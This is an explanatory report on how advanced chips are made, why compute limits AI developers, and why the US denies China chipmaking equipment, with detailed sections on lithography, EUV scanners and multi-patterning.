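# Advanced Chips as the Bottleneck for AI and Quantum Computing, and What Denying Chipmaking Equipment Does

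## How an advanced chip is made

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries an electronic circuit. The most advanced chips hold tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that make up digital circuits. Artificial intelligence (AI) depends on these chips because developers train and run their models on AI accelerators, which do very many simple calculations at once. Some quantum computers, which calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, also use parts made in chip factories. Few firms can make the most advanced chips, and those firms buy their machines from a small group of suppliers, mainly in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Since 2018 the US government has tightened its controls on exports of chips and chipmaking machines to China, and it has negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to align their controls with its own. Its stated intent, according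 to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), is to restrict China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them, and to curb the computing and AI work that relies on them.

A chip is made in a long sequence of steps, each with its own machines. A factory without a good machine for one step must find a slower, more expensive alternative or stop there, and the attempt to limit what China can make relies on this.

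### Design

Engineers at a design firm such as Nvidia decide what an AI accelerator has to do, draw up circuit diagrams and translate these into a physical layout of transistors and wires. They test the design in simulation and then send it to a factory, or fab, according to *How are microchips made?*, an overview by the Belgian chip research centre imec. A foundry is a firm that runs fabs to make chips that other firms design. The largest is TSMC of Taiwan, which makes chips for Nvidia, AMD, Apple and many others.

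A designer cannot easily take a finished layout to a different foundry, because each foundry has its own manufacturing process and the design has to fit it. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said a customer needs about five years to learn a chip technology, try it out on test chips and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity.

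The layout reaches the fab as a set of masks, plates that each hold the pattern for one exposure. The consultancy BCG found in 2023 that the number of mask layers has historically risen by 5% to 15% from one major chip generation to the next, and the number of processing steps has risen with it.

### The cycle on the wafer

The raw material is silicon from sand. Manufacturers melt and purify it, draw it out into a cylindrical rod and slice the rod into wafers, thin discs that in most modern fabs measure 300 mm across. The fab builds many chips on each wafer at once, and a saw later separates them. Each chip is called a die, both before and after cutting.

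Almost everything done to the wafer is a variation on one cycle. A machine lays a thin film of material on the surface, for example by letting gases react there. A second machine coats the film with photoresist, a substance that light changes chemically. The wafer then enters the lithography machine, or scanner. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced scanners, describes the machine as essentially a projection system. It shines ultraviolet light through the mask, shrinks the pattern with lenses or mirrors and prints it on the resist, then moves the wafer slightly and prints the next copy.

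After a bake, a chemical rinse washes away part of the resist and leaves a pattern of openings. An etching machine uses reactive gas or a chemical bath to cut through these openings into the film below. In the layers that form transistors, another machine fires charged atoms into the silicon to set how well each region conducts. The fab fills the gaps with new material, often metal, and polishes the wafer flat, because the next pattern would blur on an uneven surface. Inspection tools look for defects and check that each layer lines up with the one beneath it.

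Fabs repeat this cycle hundreds of times on each wafer, first to build the transistors and then to build the metal wiring that connects them. Li (2023) writes in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, an article for ASML, that the whole process takes thousands of steps and more than three months. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank IAPS, describes hundreds of different steps on dozens of distinct machines. The two counts are compatible because most steps recur.

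A wafer near the end of the line has been through months of processing, and an error in a late layer can ruin all of it. The machines differ in how hard they are to replace. Lithography gets the most attention because it limits how small the transistors can be, but even the best lithography scanner is useless in a fab that cannot etch or deposit material with the same precision.

### Logic, memory and the finished package

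The wafer that carries Nvidia's design holds logic chips, which do the calculating. An accelerator also needs memory for the numbers it is working on, and most of that memory is in a different kind of chip, dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge, with a transistor to control access to it. The charge leaks, so the chip has to rewrite its contents many times a second. Logic makers aim for fast switches and dense wiring, while DRAM makers try to fit in as many charge stores as they can, so the two kinds of chip come from different production lines and mostly from different firms. SK Hynix of South Korea is one of the main memory makers.

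High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of several DRAM dies stacked on top of each other and linked by vertical connections. The manufacturer supplies the stack for mounting right beside the logic die. The short distance and the large number of connections let data move much faster than it could from ordinary memory chips elsewhere on a circuit board. For AI work this matters as much as the speed of the logic, because the processor is idle until the data arrives.

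Nvidia adapted the H20 from its H100 chip for the Chinese market. According to the Congressional Research Service, the H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 but keeps fast high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Nvidia optimised it for inference, or running a model after it has been trained.

Once the wafers have passed their tests, a diamond saw cuts them into dies. For a simple product, the manufacturer then fixes one die to a base that carries signals in and out, and puts a metal lid on top to spread the heat. An AI accelerator needs a more elaborate package, which places one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks side by side on a finely wired layer. TSMC's version is CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), which Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* describes as widely used in AI. Packaging was long the cheap and easy part of chipmaking,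 but for accelerators it no longer is. In July 2026 Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. The finished accelerators go onto circuit boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into data centres.

Four kinds of firm contribute to the chip: a designer (Nvidia), a foundry (TSMC), a memory maker (SK Hynix) and equipment makers such as ASML, which supply the foundry and the memory maker. They are in different countries. According to imec's overview, the major designers are in Silicon Valley, the most advanced processors are made in Taiwan and advanced memory is made in South Korea. Taiwan's share is likely to fall somewhat, since TSMC has announced $265 billion of investment in Arizona, but Wei also said that the company was building 13 advanced fabs in Taiwan.

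### What a node name means

Chipmakers label each generation of their manufacturing technology, called a process node, with a length such as 7 nm, 5 nm or 3 nm (a nanometre, nm, is a millionth of a millimetre). Decades ago this length matched the size of a real feature on the chip, but it no longer does. The labels identify generations and do not give the physical size of every feature (Market Business News, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

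TSMC's plans show how loosely node names now match physical sizes. Its newest node is N2, or 2 nm, and the next full generation is A14, where the 14 stands for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nm. If those were real lengths, every feature would shrink to 70% of its former width and about twice as many transistors would fit in the same area. TSMC promises only close to 20% more density, with either 10% to 15% more speed at the same power or 25% to 30% less power at the same speed. The power saving would still be a large improvement for data centre operators, who pay for the electricity.

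A node name is useful for ranking one manufacturer's generations, but it is a weaker guide across manufacturers because each firm picks its own labels. A Chinese foundry's "7 nm" and TSMC's "7 nm" may differ in density, cost or the machines used to make them. TSMC counts nodes of 7 nm and below as "advanced", and these brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. AI accelerators do not always use the newest node. They moved from 4 nm to 3 nm between late 2025 and 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited in Lapedus's *Foundryecosystem Report*, and the rush has left 3 nm capacity acutely short.

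### Yield

Not every die on a wafer works. Yield is the share that does, and it decides how many chips a fab really gets out of its machines:

working dies = wafers × dies per wafer × yield

Yield, the share of dies that work, falls as dies get larger. In the simplest textbook model, defects fall on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and a die of area A has no defects with probability e^(−A×D). If D is 0.1, a die of 1 cm², about the size of a phone processor, has a 90% chance of being good. A die of 8 cm², which is near the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure and typical of big AI processors, has a chance of about 45%. A 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 65 dies of that size, so about 29 of them work. If the defect rate doubles, the small die's yield drops only to 82%, but the large die's yield drops to 20%, which cuts the number of good processors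 per wafer from about 29 to 13.

Real fabs get higher yields than this calculation predicts, because defects tend to cluster and designers add spare circuits, so a die with one dead core can still be sold. But a fab with less suitable machines still loses the most yield on the large dies that AI needs.

Stacking memory compounds the risk of damage. If each layer of a 12-layer HBM stack has a 99% chance of being added without damage, the whole stack has only about an 89% chance of being undamaged. Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, writes in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (2026) that memory dies that look healthy individually can give a much lower yield as a full stack, even before any losses in the final package.

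Firms seldom publish the yields of real products. TSMC's Wei reported a yield close to 90% for A14 two years ahead of volume production, but that was for a 256-megabit block of test memory, which is far smaller than an accelerator. The result is a good sign for the process but weak evidence of what share of large dies will work.

### What a leading fab costs

Estimates of the price of a fab vary widely, mostly because they cover different things. IAPS estimates that a new fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, with equipment making up 70% to 80% of that. A single machine costs anywhere from $5 million to $10 million at the low end to nearly $400 million for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which only ASML makes. Bajarin estimates that a fab with capacity for 50,000 wafers a month costs about $16 billion at 5 nm and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm. His numbers come from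 his firm's own model, but they are probably the better guide for a large fab at the newest node. BCG's estimate of $35 billion to $43 billion for a fab finished in 2026 is higher because it includes ten years of running costs.

Industry-wide spending is roughly consistent with this equipment share. SMM's *global 300mm fab equipment spending to reach 227 billion USD by 2029* reports a forecast by SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, that firms will spend $149 billion on equipment for 300 mm fabs in 2026 and $47.5 billion on construction, which makes equipment 76% of the total. The comparison is imprecise because much of the year's equipment goes into buildings from earlier years and the forecast includes memory fabs. Applied to Bajarin's figure for 2 nm, a share of 70% to 80% would mean about $20 billion to $24 billion of machines in a single large fab.

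Even with enough money, adding capacity takes years. Wei said in April 2026, as Focus Taiwan reported, that a contract chipmaker needs two to three years to build a fab and one to two more to begin mass production. TSMC now allows five to seven years for a new node, including development, and gives tool suppliers its plans well in advance. BCG concluded that established manufacturers with skilled staff and partners build faster and more cheaply than newcomers. Some machines can be used for more than one generation of chips. TSMC is converting 5 nm tools to make 3 nm chips, but Bajarin expects much less reuse at 2 nm and beyond, where the transistor design changes.

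Denying equipment means refusing to sell a country or firm these machines, or the parts, software and services that keep them running, and often pressing other suppliers to refuse as well. A ban on finished chips, such as the US controls that covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022, stops the buyer from importing accelerators but not from making its own. Denying equipment is meant to prevent that too. A chip ban can hurt the buyer as soon as its stocks run low, whereas a missing machine may take years to affect a fab's output.

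## Why computing power limits what AI developers can do

Withholding chipmaking machines from a country slows its AI work only if developers there need advanced chips in large numbers and have no good substitute. The US government has acted on the view that both are true. An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled staff and compute, which is the amount of calculation available to train or run models. A rival can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical goods that few firms can make and that a government can count and stop at a border.

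In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips with uranium, which allowed the states that secured it to set rules for others and limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They also expect AI agents to do much of the work of skilled staff, which would make a country's economic strength depend partly on how many chips it had to run them. This second argument is a forecast, whereas today's dependence on chips is easier to check because most of it can be calculated.

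### The arithmetic of a training run

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and adjusts its internal numbers over and over. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total depends on four quantities:

total compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

Speed here means the chips' peak rate. Utilisation is the share of that peak they achieve in practice, which is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

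Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10^26 operations and has chips that can do 10^15 a second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. At 35% utilisation, each chip does 3.5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, each chip does 2.7 × 10^21 operations, so the developer needs about 37,000 chips. With chips a third as fast, it needs about 110,000 to finish in the same time.

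| Speed per chip (operations per second) | Utilisation | Time | Chips needed for 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^15 | 35% | 90 days | 37,000 |
| 10^15 | 15% | 90 days | 86,000 |
| a third of 10^15 | 35% | 90 days | 110,000 |
| a third of 10^15 | 35% | 270 days | 37,000 |

The last row shows that a developer with slow chips can also train for longer. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and 270 days is already that long.

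The 15% utilisation in the second row is realistic. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for the main part of training on Nvidia's H800. They chose a lower range than usual because the H800 moves data more slowly than the H100, although its peak speed is the same. Utilisation also tends to fall as chips are added, because more of them have to exchange results, so 110,000 is probably an underestimate.

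Slow chips also cost more to use unless they rent for a third of the price of fast chips or less, because the same run takes three times as many chip-hours. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run costs $120 million to $240 million on fast chips.

The example is modest by current standards. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, or 1.1 to 5 times the chip-days in the example.

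How much slower a restricted buyer's chips are depends on the current export rules. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chips outside US export control perform 23.6 times better than chips under it, and that proposed rule changes could cut the gap to 3.54 times. If these figures are treated as plain ratios of speed, a restricted developer would need about 870,000 chips in place of the 37,000 under the first gap, and about 130,000 under the second. A developer with enough money might manage 130,000 chips, but could hardly manage 870,000.

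### What a shortage hits first

Developers use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments that help them decide what to train, and to serve users, which is called inference. Final training runs take a small part of the money, though they get most of the public attention. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. About 10% of the $5 billion went to final training runs, and the rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

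Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese developers, which had to publish accounts when they listed their shares in Hong Kong. Final training runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The estimates have wide error bars and measure spending rather than computation. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending, because they usually keep chips less busy than final runs do.

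A developer short of chips can therefore protect its next big training run by cutting elsewhere. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, seems to limit service to customers before it cuts research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went on serving users, while at least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds, went on training, research and internal use. Anthropic told investors that customer demand had consistently exceeded its compute, though it does not disclose how it divides its chips.

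Anthropic can buy as many chips as it can find and pay for, but it still runs short. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the nearly $700 billion the large cloud companies planned to invest that year would not fully meet demand. Rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

A strong new model from a country under export controls is weak evidence that its developers have enough chips. A shortage would lead them to slow or ration services and skip experiments before it showed in their new models. A developer with few users has little service to cut, so it would cut experiments first.

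### How fast the leaders are growing

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times. That is a total increase of roughly 10,000-fold. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times as many as the worked example.

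This trend is less certain for the last two years than for earlier years. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, and growth has not been smooth. OpenAI had used about 100 times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5 broke this pattern, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*.

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, faster chips and longer training runs. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the peak speed of the leading clusters rose 2.5 times a year from 2019 to 2025. Each year these clusters had about 1.6 times as many chips, and each chip was about 1.6 times as fast. Del Sozzo and colleagues found the same growth in chip speed, with the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubling every 1.43 years. Epoch AI finds that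 training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Together, faster clusters and longer runs explain growth of 3.5 times a year (2.5 × 1.4), which is less than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. The rest presumably comes from better utilisation, number formats with fewer bits and differences between the datasets.

Epoch AI projects that the leading runs will reach the nine-month limit on training time around 2027. After that, developers will need even more chips, or faster ones, to keep increasing computing power at the same pace.

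Developers are already building at that scale. The largest cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Its successor, Colossus 2, had computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s by November 2026. At 35% utilisation, the whole site would finish the example run in a little over two days. Epoch AI reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

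The leaders can grow this fast partly because they still use a minority of the world's chips, so for now they can outgrow chip production by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute rose from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, when the five best-resourced developers together probably had less than half of the world total. Developers confined to a small domestic supply have much less room to expand this way. If a developer started level with the leaders and its compute stayed flat while their training runs grew fivefold a year, it would have a fifth of their compute after one year and a twenty-fifth after two.

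### Ways around the shortage

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less calculation. Estimates made in 2025 of this gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold a year to far more, which shows how hard it is to measure. Even at threefold a year, a model that needs 37,000 chips today would need about 12,000 next year and 4,000 the year after.

This is a good argument against expecting a chip shortage to keep any fixed capability out of reach for long, but a weaker one against the claim that compute decides who leads. A developer with more chips can use the same improved algorithms and get more out of them. It can also find better algorithms sooner, since algorithmic research consists largely of running experiments, which use most of the research compute.

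But followers don't have to repeat all of those experiments. Denain and Wu note that a lagging developer can learn from publications and rumours, or just from knowing that something is possible. It can also train its model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with Claude, in over 13 million exchanges. If followers skip experiments, final training runs should make up a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that but Z.ai's 12.3% does not, and Denain and Wu rightly don't conclude much from three companies. Distillation probably does save a follower compute, though nobody has shown how much, and it only works while someone else has a better model to copy.

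Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, seem to make the problem easier still, because a country without enough chips to train a model could download one instead. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model in October 2026, from Z.ai, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities in general to become widely available in less than a year.

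A downloaded model still needs chips to run. One researcher can test it on a few, but a ministry, an army or a national software industry that wants to use it all day needs a great many, and the chip shortage already limits inference. A delay of six or seven months could matter a lot in a contest to find and repair software flaws, but hardly at all for office work.

Some analysts expect electricity to limit AI developers before chips do. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading cluster in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. They think the industry can probably supply the chips and the money, and they expect power to be the main constraint, although developers could spread a training run over several sites. This is a serious objection to treating chips as the bottleneck in the United States, but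 the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, TSMC's chief executive complained that a lack of packaging capacity was holding back his customers. Epoch AI estimates that builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years, less time than TSMC needs to bring a new fab into mass production. Financing does not look like the immediate limit either, judging by Anthropic's expansion, the test case in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

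A power shortage makes better chips more valuable. Colossus drew about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the example run needs 55 megawatts with fast chips and 165 with slow ones that each draw the same power. Pilz and colleagues found that compute per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely because the chips got better.

The claim that talent is the real bottleneck is harder to test. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), a blog post that repeats Epoch AI's estimates, puts compute at 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, well above staff. This is thin evidence against the claim, because a few dozen exceptional researchers could make more difference than another billion dollars of chips while accounting for very little of the spending. Talent and compute are also becoming harder to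 separate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents about every month, so some of the work that staff used to do now uses compute.

### The official case for denial

American officials made the case for denial in autumn 2022. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. Because advanced logic and memory chips were foundational, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also made attracting scientific talent a separate part of the strategy.

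Three weeks later the US Commerce Department put this into practice with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). To justify the rule, the Bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to make its military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for electronic warfare and radar. It also cited China's use of advanced computing for calculations to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and objected to the use of AI to surveil Chinese citizens.

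The Bureau extended the controls to chipmaking equipment because it judged that China's ability to make such chips at home would itself harm US interests. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell where an item would end up. The rule therefore requires Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, even when they cannot determine the end use.

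Some of these reasons are stronger than others. The Bureau did not estimate how much compute any of the military uses needs, so it is hard to say how many chips China would have to lose before those uses suffered. Weapons simulation may gain little from the newest AI chips, because scientific computing often needs 64-bit precision and Nvidia has given 64-bit units a lower priority. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of these units doubles only every two to four years.

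Sullivan treats AI as a general source of strength, so his argument does not depend on any particular weapon, and in his view every month of delay has some value. The weakness is that he does not define how large a lead is enough, and so gives no point at which the drawbacks of denial would outweigh the gain.

McGuire (2025) explains in *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, why supporters of denial care even more about chipmaking machines than about chips. He worked on these policies in government and advocates for them. He said that the best American AI chips were five times better than China's best and that the United States made far more of them, giving it its largest advantage in AI. He thinks that advantage will last only while China cannot make such chips itself, so he calls equipment controls the foundation of all US efforts to protect technology.

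## Why lithography is the hardest step to replace

A fab that loses one supplier of etching machines can often find another in the United States or Japan, but it has almost no alternative to ASML for lithography scanners. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. It also ships 90% of immersion scanners, which print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that argues for tighter controls.

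The Dutch government has kept EUV scanners out of China since 2019. But Chinese fabs have bought many immersion scanners, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses them to make chips that supporters of the ban expected it to prevent. This takes many extra steps because of the physics of printing with light.

### The smallest line a scanner can print

A scanner lights only a narrow strip of the mask at a time. The mask sweeps through the strip while the wafer moves the opposite way at a quarter of the speed, because the optics shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size. Light spreads out when it passes through a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the wider the spread. The optics have to catch enough of that light to rebuild the pattern on the wafer, which limits how fine it can be:

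half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The pitch is the distance from one line to the next in a row of parallel lines, and the half-pitch is the width of one line if lines and gaps are equally wide. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can collect. The factor k1 covers everything else, such as the angle of the light, the mask and the photoresist. ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* puts the physical limit of k1 at 0.25.

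The limit comes from the way optics form an image. A row of lines with pitch p splits light into several beams, and the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by wavelength / p. The optics must capture at least two of these beams, because one beam alone produces an even glow. With slanted light, two neighbouring beams can enter at opposite edges of the optics, where the sines of their angles differ by twice the numerical aperture. The smallest pitch is therefore wavelength / (2 × aperture), and the smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × wavelength / aperture.

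Fabs work somewhat above the limit. At k1 = 0.3, an EUV scanner with an aperture of 0.33 prints a half-pitch of 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12 nm. An immersion scanner prints 0.3 × 193 / 1.35, or about 43 nm. The EUV wavelength is 14 times shorter, but the EUV scanner's aperture is only a quarter as large, so its half-pitch is about 3.5 times smaller.

| Scanner | Wavelength | Aperture | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.3 | Half-pitch at k1 = 0.25 | Resolution ASML states |
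| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm | 38 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm | 13 nm |
| High-aperture EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm | 6 nm | 8 nm |

Immersion scanners use water to raise the numerical aperture, which cannot exceed 1 in air, however large the lens. Water bends light more strongly than air does, and according to ASML's *Lenses & mirrors*, it lets the company's best DUV optics reach 1.35. No commercial scanner uses a liquid that would raise the aperture much further, so immersion machines are close to the limit of what they can print in one exposure.

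The finest pitch an immersion scanner can print in one exposure is about 76 nm, which is much too coarse for the densest layers of advanced chips. For the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* The densest wiring they found had a pitch of about 40 nm, almost half the immersion limit. An EUV scanner can print a pitch of about 26 nm in one exposure.

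### Inside an EUV machine

In an immersion scanner, a laser produces the 193 nm light directly. No laser suitable for a factory emits at 13.5 nm, so ASML's machine has to make the light from tin. A nozzle fires 50,000 droplets a second into a vacuum chamber, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, and a carbon dioxide laser hits each droplet twice. The first, weaker pulse flattens the droplet into a disc. The second turns the disc into a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose up to 13 electrons each. The plasma glows at many wavelengths, including 13.5 nm.

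The collector, a curved mirror next to the plasma, gathers the light and sends it towards the mask. Tin spatter would soon ruin an unprotected mirror, so a stream of gas turns stray tin into compounds and carries them away, as Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* describes, and a collector now lasts well over a year.

Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machine uses mirrors instead of lenses. A single surface would reflect very little of the light, so each mirror has more than 100 thin layers whose reflections add together. The German firm Zeiss polishes the mirrors until any remaining bumps are smaller than an atom. According to ASML, if a mirror were as big as Germany, its tallest bump would be 1 mm high. Air also absorbs EUV light, so the light has to travel through a near-vacuum, where the wafer and mask must move at high speed.

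Every mirror absorbs part of the light. Laser Focus World (2017) reported that, to print 100 wafers an hour, a machine needed more than 200 watts from the source to get about 0.55 watts onto the wafer, or roughly one part in 360. Current sources produce about 600 watts, using lasers of up to 40 kilowatts.

Because of these losses, output depends heavily on source power, since the photoresist needs a certain amount of light energy per area before it changes. At a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, which ASML uses for its published speeds, a 300 mm wafer needs about 21 joules for each exposure. A machine with 0.55 watts at the wafer and its light on 60% of the time delivers about 1,190 joules an hour, enough for 56 wafers. Reaching the 100 wafers an hour in the 2017 figures would take a more sensitive photoresist, with a dose of about 17 millijoules per square centimetre. With a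 lower dose, fewer particles of light land on each feature, so random printing errors become more common.

ASML's NXE:3800E now exposes more than 220 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules, according to van Gerven in *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools*. This requires delivering an average of about 1.3 watts to each wafer, four times the 2017 benchmark.

The stages, the tables that carry the wafers, also affect output. The machine has two, so it can measure one wafer while it exposes another. Faster stages shorten the time between exposures, when the light goes unused. ASML plans to raise source power to 1,000 watts by 2030 and expects this to yield 330 wafers an hour. Power would rise 67% but output only 50%, probably because the machine will still lose time to movement. *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (van Gerven, 2026) gives a longer-term projection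 of 400 to 500 wafers an hour, at which point source power should no longer limit the machine.

Immersion scanners expose wafers faster than EUV scanners. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists 330 wafers an hour for that model, so two immersion exposures take only about a third more machine time than one EUV exposure on an NXE:3800E, and four take 2.7 times as long. If scanner time were the only drawback, a fab could tolerate a good deal of repeated exposure.

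### Printing one layer in several passes

Chipmakers call the repetition multi-patterning, and it comes in two main forms. The more direct one, litho-etch repeats, splits the lines of a layer between two masks. Suppose a fab wants lines 40 nm apart. The first mask contains every second line, so its lines are 80 nm apart, a spacing an immersion scanner can print. The fab exposes this pattern and etches it into a hard film above the layer it wants to shape. Then it strips the photoresist, applies a fresh coat and exposes the second mask, shifted sideways by 40 nm. A second etch adds these lines to the hard film, and a last etch transfers the whole pattern into the layer below. A layer too fine or irregular for two masks needs three or four.

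The other form, self-aligned double patterning, needs only one exposure to double the number of lines:

1. The scanner prints lines 80 nm apart, and the fab etches them into a temporary film so that a row of ridges remains.
2. A deposition machine covers everything, including the sides of the ridges, with a thin film of even thickness.
3. An etching machine cuts straight down. It clears the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
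4. A chemical removes the ridges. Two walls remain for each one, 40 nm apart.
5. The fab uses these walls as the pattern for the etch into the layer below.

The width of the ridge and the thickness of the film set the distance between the ridge's two walls, so the scanner does not have to place a second pattern between the lines of the first. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab treats the walls as new ridges and repeats the procedure, which turns lines 128 nm apart into lines 32 nm apart. The method only makes regular rows of lines, so the fab has to cut them into useful shapes with more exposures, which do need accurate placement.

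### What the extra passes cost

The number of extra exposures depends on the chip. The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps at 7 nm, based on a 2016 trade article. It says immersion scanners must print the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times, which would add 12 to 36 exposures. It concludes that Chinese fabs use 1.5 to 2 times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. But adding 12 to 36 exposures to 80 is an increase of only 15% to 45%. The institute's higher estimate makes sense if it leaves out the coarse layers, which fabs can print on older scanners without immersion, but the institute does not show that calculation.

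Extra exposures also add error, because one pattern cannot be placed exactly on another. This placement error is called overlay. ASML gives 2.5 nm for the NXT:1980Fi when a wafer moves between matched machines, and 0.9 nm for the NXE:3800E. If the two exposures of a split layer each miss their target independently by 2.5 nm, the gap between neighbouring lines is off by about 3.5 nm (2.5 × √2), which is serious when the gap should be 20 nm wide. A single EUV exposure avoids this error because it prints all the lines together.

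Fabs can reduce the error in several ways, as a pseudonymous lithography engineer explains (Lithos Graphien, in *Litho World & Commerce*). They can send a wafer back to the same scanner for every critical exposure, which nearly halves the error. They can also measure more points on each wafer, run the scanner more slowly, or strip and reprint any layer that turns out badly. All of these methods use up capacity. If a fab has to reprint 30% of its wafers, it needs about 30% more scanners.

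Most fabs run matched sets of scanners instead of tying wafers to one machine, so that a breakdown doesn't hold up all the wafers waiting for it. A scanner from another maker is hard to fit into such a set. That may partly explain why Japan's Nikon cannot get its immersion scanners into advanced fabs, even though @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, considers them as good as ASML's. SMIC has tested a Chinese immersion scanner, but it resembles a model ASML introduced in 2008, according to a Financial Times comparison reported by Tom's Hardware.

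Extra passes also delay the wafers. A fab takes more than three months to finish a wafer with about 80 lithography steps, so each step and the work around it takes a little over a day on average. At that rate, 12 to 36 more passes would add two to six weeks. The delay is probably shorter for self-aligned methods, which need fewer exposures. But engineers at a fab that is still improving its process would learn the results of each change later than their competitors.

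Each pass is also another chance for a particle or a bad etch to ruin a die. If each pass spoils 0.5% of the dies, 12 passes spoil about 6% and 36 spoil about 17%. These rates are illustrative, since fabs keep the real ones secret.

### How SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV

SMIC was selling 7 nm chips by 2022. It improved the process twice, and Huawei, its main customer for advanced chips, used the second version, N+2, for the Kirin 9000s phone processor in 2023. This was a smaller advance than it seemed, because SMIC was following a method that had already worked for TSMC, which made its first 7 nm chips with immersion scanners by printing a handful of critical layers in three or four passes.

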